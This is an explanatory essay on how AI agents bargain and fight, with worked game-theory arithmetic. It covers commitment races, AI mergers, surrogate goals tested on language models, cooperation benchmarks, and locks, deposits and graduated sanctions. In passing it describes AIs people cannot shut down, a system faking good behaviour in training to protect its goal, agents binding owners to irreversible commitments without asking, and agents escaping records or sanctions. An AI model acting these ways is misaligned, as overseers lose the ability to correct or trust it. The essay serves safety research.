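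A faction may have to decide before it knows what its rival has done. Let q be the chance that B has already committed, and assume that B will yield if it has not. Committing is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q to A, while yielding is worth 3(1 − q) + q. Committing is better if q is below 2/13, about 15 percent. If both sides commit with that probability, they collide in about 2.4 percent of encounters. A faction with 30 such encounters would have roughly an even chance of at least one collision.

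Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure could make AI systems commit before they have thought enough. In his example, two AGIs each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

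The two rules can produce nearly the same split. Suppose A values a cluster of computers at the square root of its share, because the first few machines matter most to it, while B's value is proportional to its share. If a fight would leave both with nothing, A gets 33 percent of the cluster under the Nash solution and 38 percent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If A is committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they will destroy the whole cluster in a dispute over about a twentieth of it.

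Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems that foresee this problem could fall into it, because all of them would benefit from thinking longer but each gains by committing sooner. People today rarely make threats that they would harm themselves by carrying out, but he notes that an AI might be able to bind itself by editing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He said he held these claims weakly. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution for superintelligent systems, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and was left hoping that the method would at least keep slightly conflicting demands from leading to disaster.

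Conditional commitments could prevent some conflicts over incompatible demands. A could commit to demanding 60 percent of the cluster unless B has already bound itself to an incompatible demand. If both sides make their commitments conditional, both can back down. But if B sees A's condition first, it can bind itself unconditionally and force A to back down, so A may prefer to leave the condition out. A waiting period before commitments become final would give both sides time to notice a clash, but it could also start a new race to make the last change before the deadline.

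### Merging into one system

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trading means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers and staff may pursue their own interests. Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to take over from them. If they built it to want only what they had agreed on, it would have no other interests to pursue.

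Merging could solve the commitment problem caused by shifting power. In the earlier example with ten periods, B attacked at once, and each side could expect only 4.0 of the 10 prizes. A merged system that served both equally would be worth 5.0 to each, and A could not demand better terms later because it would no longer exist as a separate party.

The merged system would maximise a weighted sum of the two original goals:

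U = w × UA + (1 − w) × UB

A's share of the cluster depends on both the weight w and how each side's value grows with its share. If value is proportional to share, a weight of 0.51 gives A the whole cluster, because every machine adds slightly more to U when it works for A. If value is the square root of share, the same weight gives A 52 percent, and A needs a weight of about 0.55 to get 60 percent. The parties would therefore do better to agree first on an outcome that reflects what each could expect from a fight, and then work out the weight that produces it.

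When values are proportional, the parties can draw lots instead. The merged system could have a 60 percent chance of serving only A and a 40 percent chance of serving only B. The loser could not go back on the result, as it might after an ordinary draw, because it would already have handed over its machines. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one. A system that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, but two rivals who can't divide a prize may accept only a system that does.

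The main difficulty is checking the new system's goal, because nobody can yet reliably read a goal from the numbers inside a neural network. With proportional values, a hidden bias that raised w from 0.49 to 0.51 would transfer the entire cluster from B to A. The two sides could supervise the training together and test the result, but the system might behave differently once it had real power. They would also have to hand over their machines to the new system. Whoever went first could be cheated, so they might take turns handing over a few at a time, though either could still keep a secret reserve.

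Merging could also leave people worse off. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live comfortably alongside far more capable robots if both relied on the same laws. Dai's later essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The essay also says that an AI that allows people to shut it down seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings a large advantage, developers would be under pressure to build AIs that people can't shut down. The case for merging so far rests on theory, not on tests with current models.

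### Redirecting threats

Some disputes will still end in threats, and a surrogate goal is meant to make those threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him, and he can tell it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as it does about the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will give in as often as before. If it refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

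If the agent refuses 30 percent of such threats, and the advertising would do $1,000 of damage, the change saves Bob an average of $300 per threat. Alice is no worse off, because she pays the same amount and has the same chance of getting her way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the broader idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them as well off or better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two factions could agree that if their demands clash, they will fight only over the disputed cluster and leave the power grid alone. Each would still demand exactly what it would have demanded without the agreement. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research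 Agenda*, stresses that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AGIs went to war because they didn't agree on that.

A surrogate goal has to be believable, and the agent has to give it the right weight. If Bob's agent cares too little about burned money, Alice will go back to threatening him with advertising. If it cares too much, it will give in more often and Bob will lose more. A party that knows fights have become less harmful may also demand more, which gives its rival a reason to reject the arrangement. So it may be important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other commitments.

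People could also rule out such arrangements by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. That is a sensible safety rule, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Safe improvements may also be hard to find. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the parties can check only afterwards. In some cases it gives efficient methods for deciding whether an improvement exists, but it proves that other cases are NP-hard, which means the work can grow enormously with the size of the problem.

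Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spread rumours about the restaurant in one version and to burn an equivalent amount of money in the other. The aim was for a model to give in to both threats equally often.

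Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a method that used three separate requests. In the first, the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it translates that threat into the ordinary threat, and in the third, it responds to the translation. The third request doesn't reveal that the real threat was harmless. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so only 55 scenarios produced usable results.

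The models also had to ignore burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed a model's chance of stepping in by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. These tests covered only the party receiving the threat. Researchers still need to test whether the party making the threat would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threats, since the goal helps only if both happen.

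### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Agents that share a company network or marketplace may not need such unusual devices, because the owner can set rules and enforce them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several arrangements using six models and four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points. On the scale below, 0 percent is the average payoff when everyone acts selfishly, and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

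| Arrangement | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation, with longer records | Players also see how their partner's past partners behaved | 23% |
| Reputation | Players change partners but see the new partner's record | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% |
| Mediator | Players can let a third party act for them | 70% |
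| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

A contract for the server example could require any agent that seizes to pay 2 to the other. Seizing from an agent that shares would then bring 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from sharing. Alternatively, a mediator could share if both agents let it act for them, and seize if only one did. An agent that refused to use the mediator would then get at most 2. The mediator works like the program that cooperates only with its copy, except that neither agent has to read the other's code.

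The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to the models that score best. In that simulation, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached at least 99 percent, so competition between models did not undermine cooperation. However, the game's rules guaranteed every contract payment. Two factions with no authority above them would need another guarantee, such as money held by a third party that both trust.

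Cooperation also depends heavily on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round of games with a known end. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible, then all defected.

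A deposit can keep punishment possible after the last round. An agent would hand it over before starting and get it back only after passing an inspection. Seizing the server gains an agent 1 point, so if the inspection catches a quarter of seizures, the deposit has to be worth more than 4 points to deter a seizure.

### Identity, locks, sanctions and appeals

Deposits and reputations work only if an agent can't escape its record by changing its name. Signed messages, like those on OpenAI's message board, don't stop an owner from deleting an agent with a bad record and starting a new instance with a new key. A marketplace could register the person or company behind each agent and keep one record and one deposit for all of that owner's agents. Registration would identify who is responsible for an agent, but it wouldn't reveal the agent's goals.

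Locks deal with disputes over shared files and machines. While one agent holds a lock, the system rejects changes from the others. The lock should expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, so that an agent that crashes cannot block the others indefinitely. Agents that need locks on two files should always request them in the same order. Otherwise, two agents may each hold one lock and wait forever for the other lock.

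A lock would have stopped Anthropic's three coding agents from overwriting one another's work, but it would not have settled which programming language to use. A lock also does not stop an agent that has an administrator's password. The system has to enforce the lock, whereas the "holds" on OpenAI's message board relied on goodwill.

Graduated sanctions begin with a warning and become harsher with each offence, for example by slowing the agent down, then suspending it, and finally removing it. They start gently because monitors make mistakes. If a monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of honest actions, a rule that removed agents at the first flag would remove about 87 percent of honest agents within 100 actions. If removal took seven flags, the rule would remove only about 0.4 percent of them. A cheating agent that was flagged on half its actions would last about 14 actions. That delay is acceptable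 for minor offences, but an agent that can wipe a data centre with one command could do so before it was removed, so the most dangerous actions need approval in advance.

Unlike these rules, a human arbiter can change the instructions that caused the dispute. In Anthropic's experiment, a person could have ended the fight by choosing one language. But the arbiter has to respond. In both DeepMind's mathematics experiment and the vending-machine simulation, agents complained to people or managers who did nothing.

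Arbitration also takes time. If a thousand agents each raised one dispute a day, and each dispute took ten minutes to settle, about 21 people would have to work eight hours a day to settle them all. Agents could handle routine cases under published rules and pass the rest to people. While a dispute is pending, the system should pause the disputed work and restore what was there before the dispute. If it only paused the work, an agent could seize a server and keep it during the appeal.

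### When systems that obey their owners still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, argue that separate work on conflict is sometimes needed even if every AI system is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its owner wants. They are concerned with conflict that the owners would not endorse. If both owners want to fight, better bargaining software will not help much, and the task is to change the owners' minds.

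They describe three ways in which intent-aligned systems could still end up in a conflict that nobody wanted:

- Developers could settle on designs that cannot prove facts about themselves or make binding promises, and find out too late that they need both.
- AI systems could unintentionally distort what their owners want, for example by giving one-sided advice during a crisis.
- A catastrophe could leave the owners unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

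AI agents can also prevent an agreement by making irreversible commitments without asking their owners, even when they are trying to do what their owners want. For example, a purchasing agent told to negotiate hard might bind itself never to pay more than $90 for a part, while the supplier's agent, with similar instructions, binds itself never to accept less than $95. Both owners would gladly have settled at $92, but neither agent can now change its position.

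An owner who can still intervene may be able to undo such a mistake, so work on conflict is most useful where a decision is hard to reverse and the owner will not be there to correct it. One of the directions Clifton and colleagues tentatively consider most promising is bargaining research that would keep intent-aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions.

Such work might also help with systems that do not share their owners' goals. A system may learn to behave well in training only to protect the goal it already has, and further training may then do little to change that goal. Clifton and colleagues suggest that before this happens, even rough changes to the training material could make the system less spiteful or less willing to take risks. It might still be dangerous to people, but it would be less inclined to fight other AIs.

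Making each AI agent accept human correction may not make a group of them accept it, according to a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that the Cooperative AI Foundation cites.

Critics ask why people should do this research now, since AI systems powerful enough to fight a catastrophic war could presumably invent better agreements than people can. DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but thinks that earlier decisions by AIs or people could prevent this. His *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out plans to test whether current models already recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. The results may not apply to much more capable systems, but developers could use them to learn which mistakes to correct before agents can make binding commitments.
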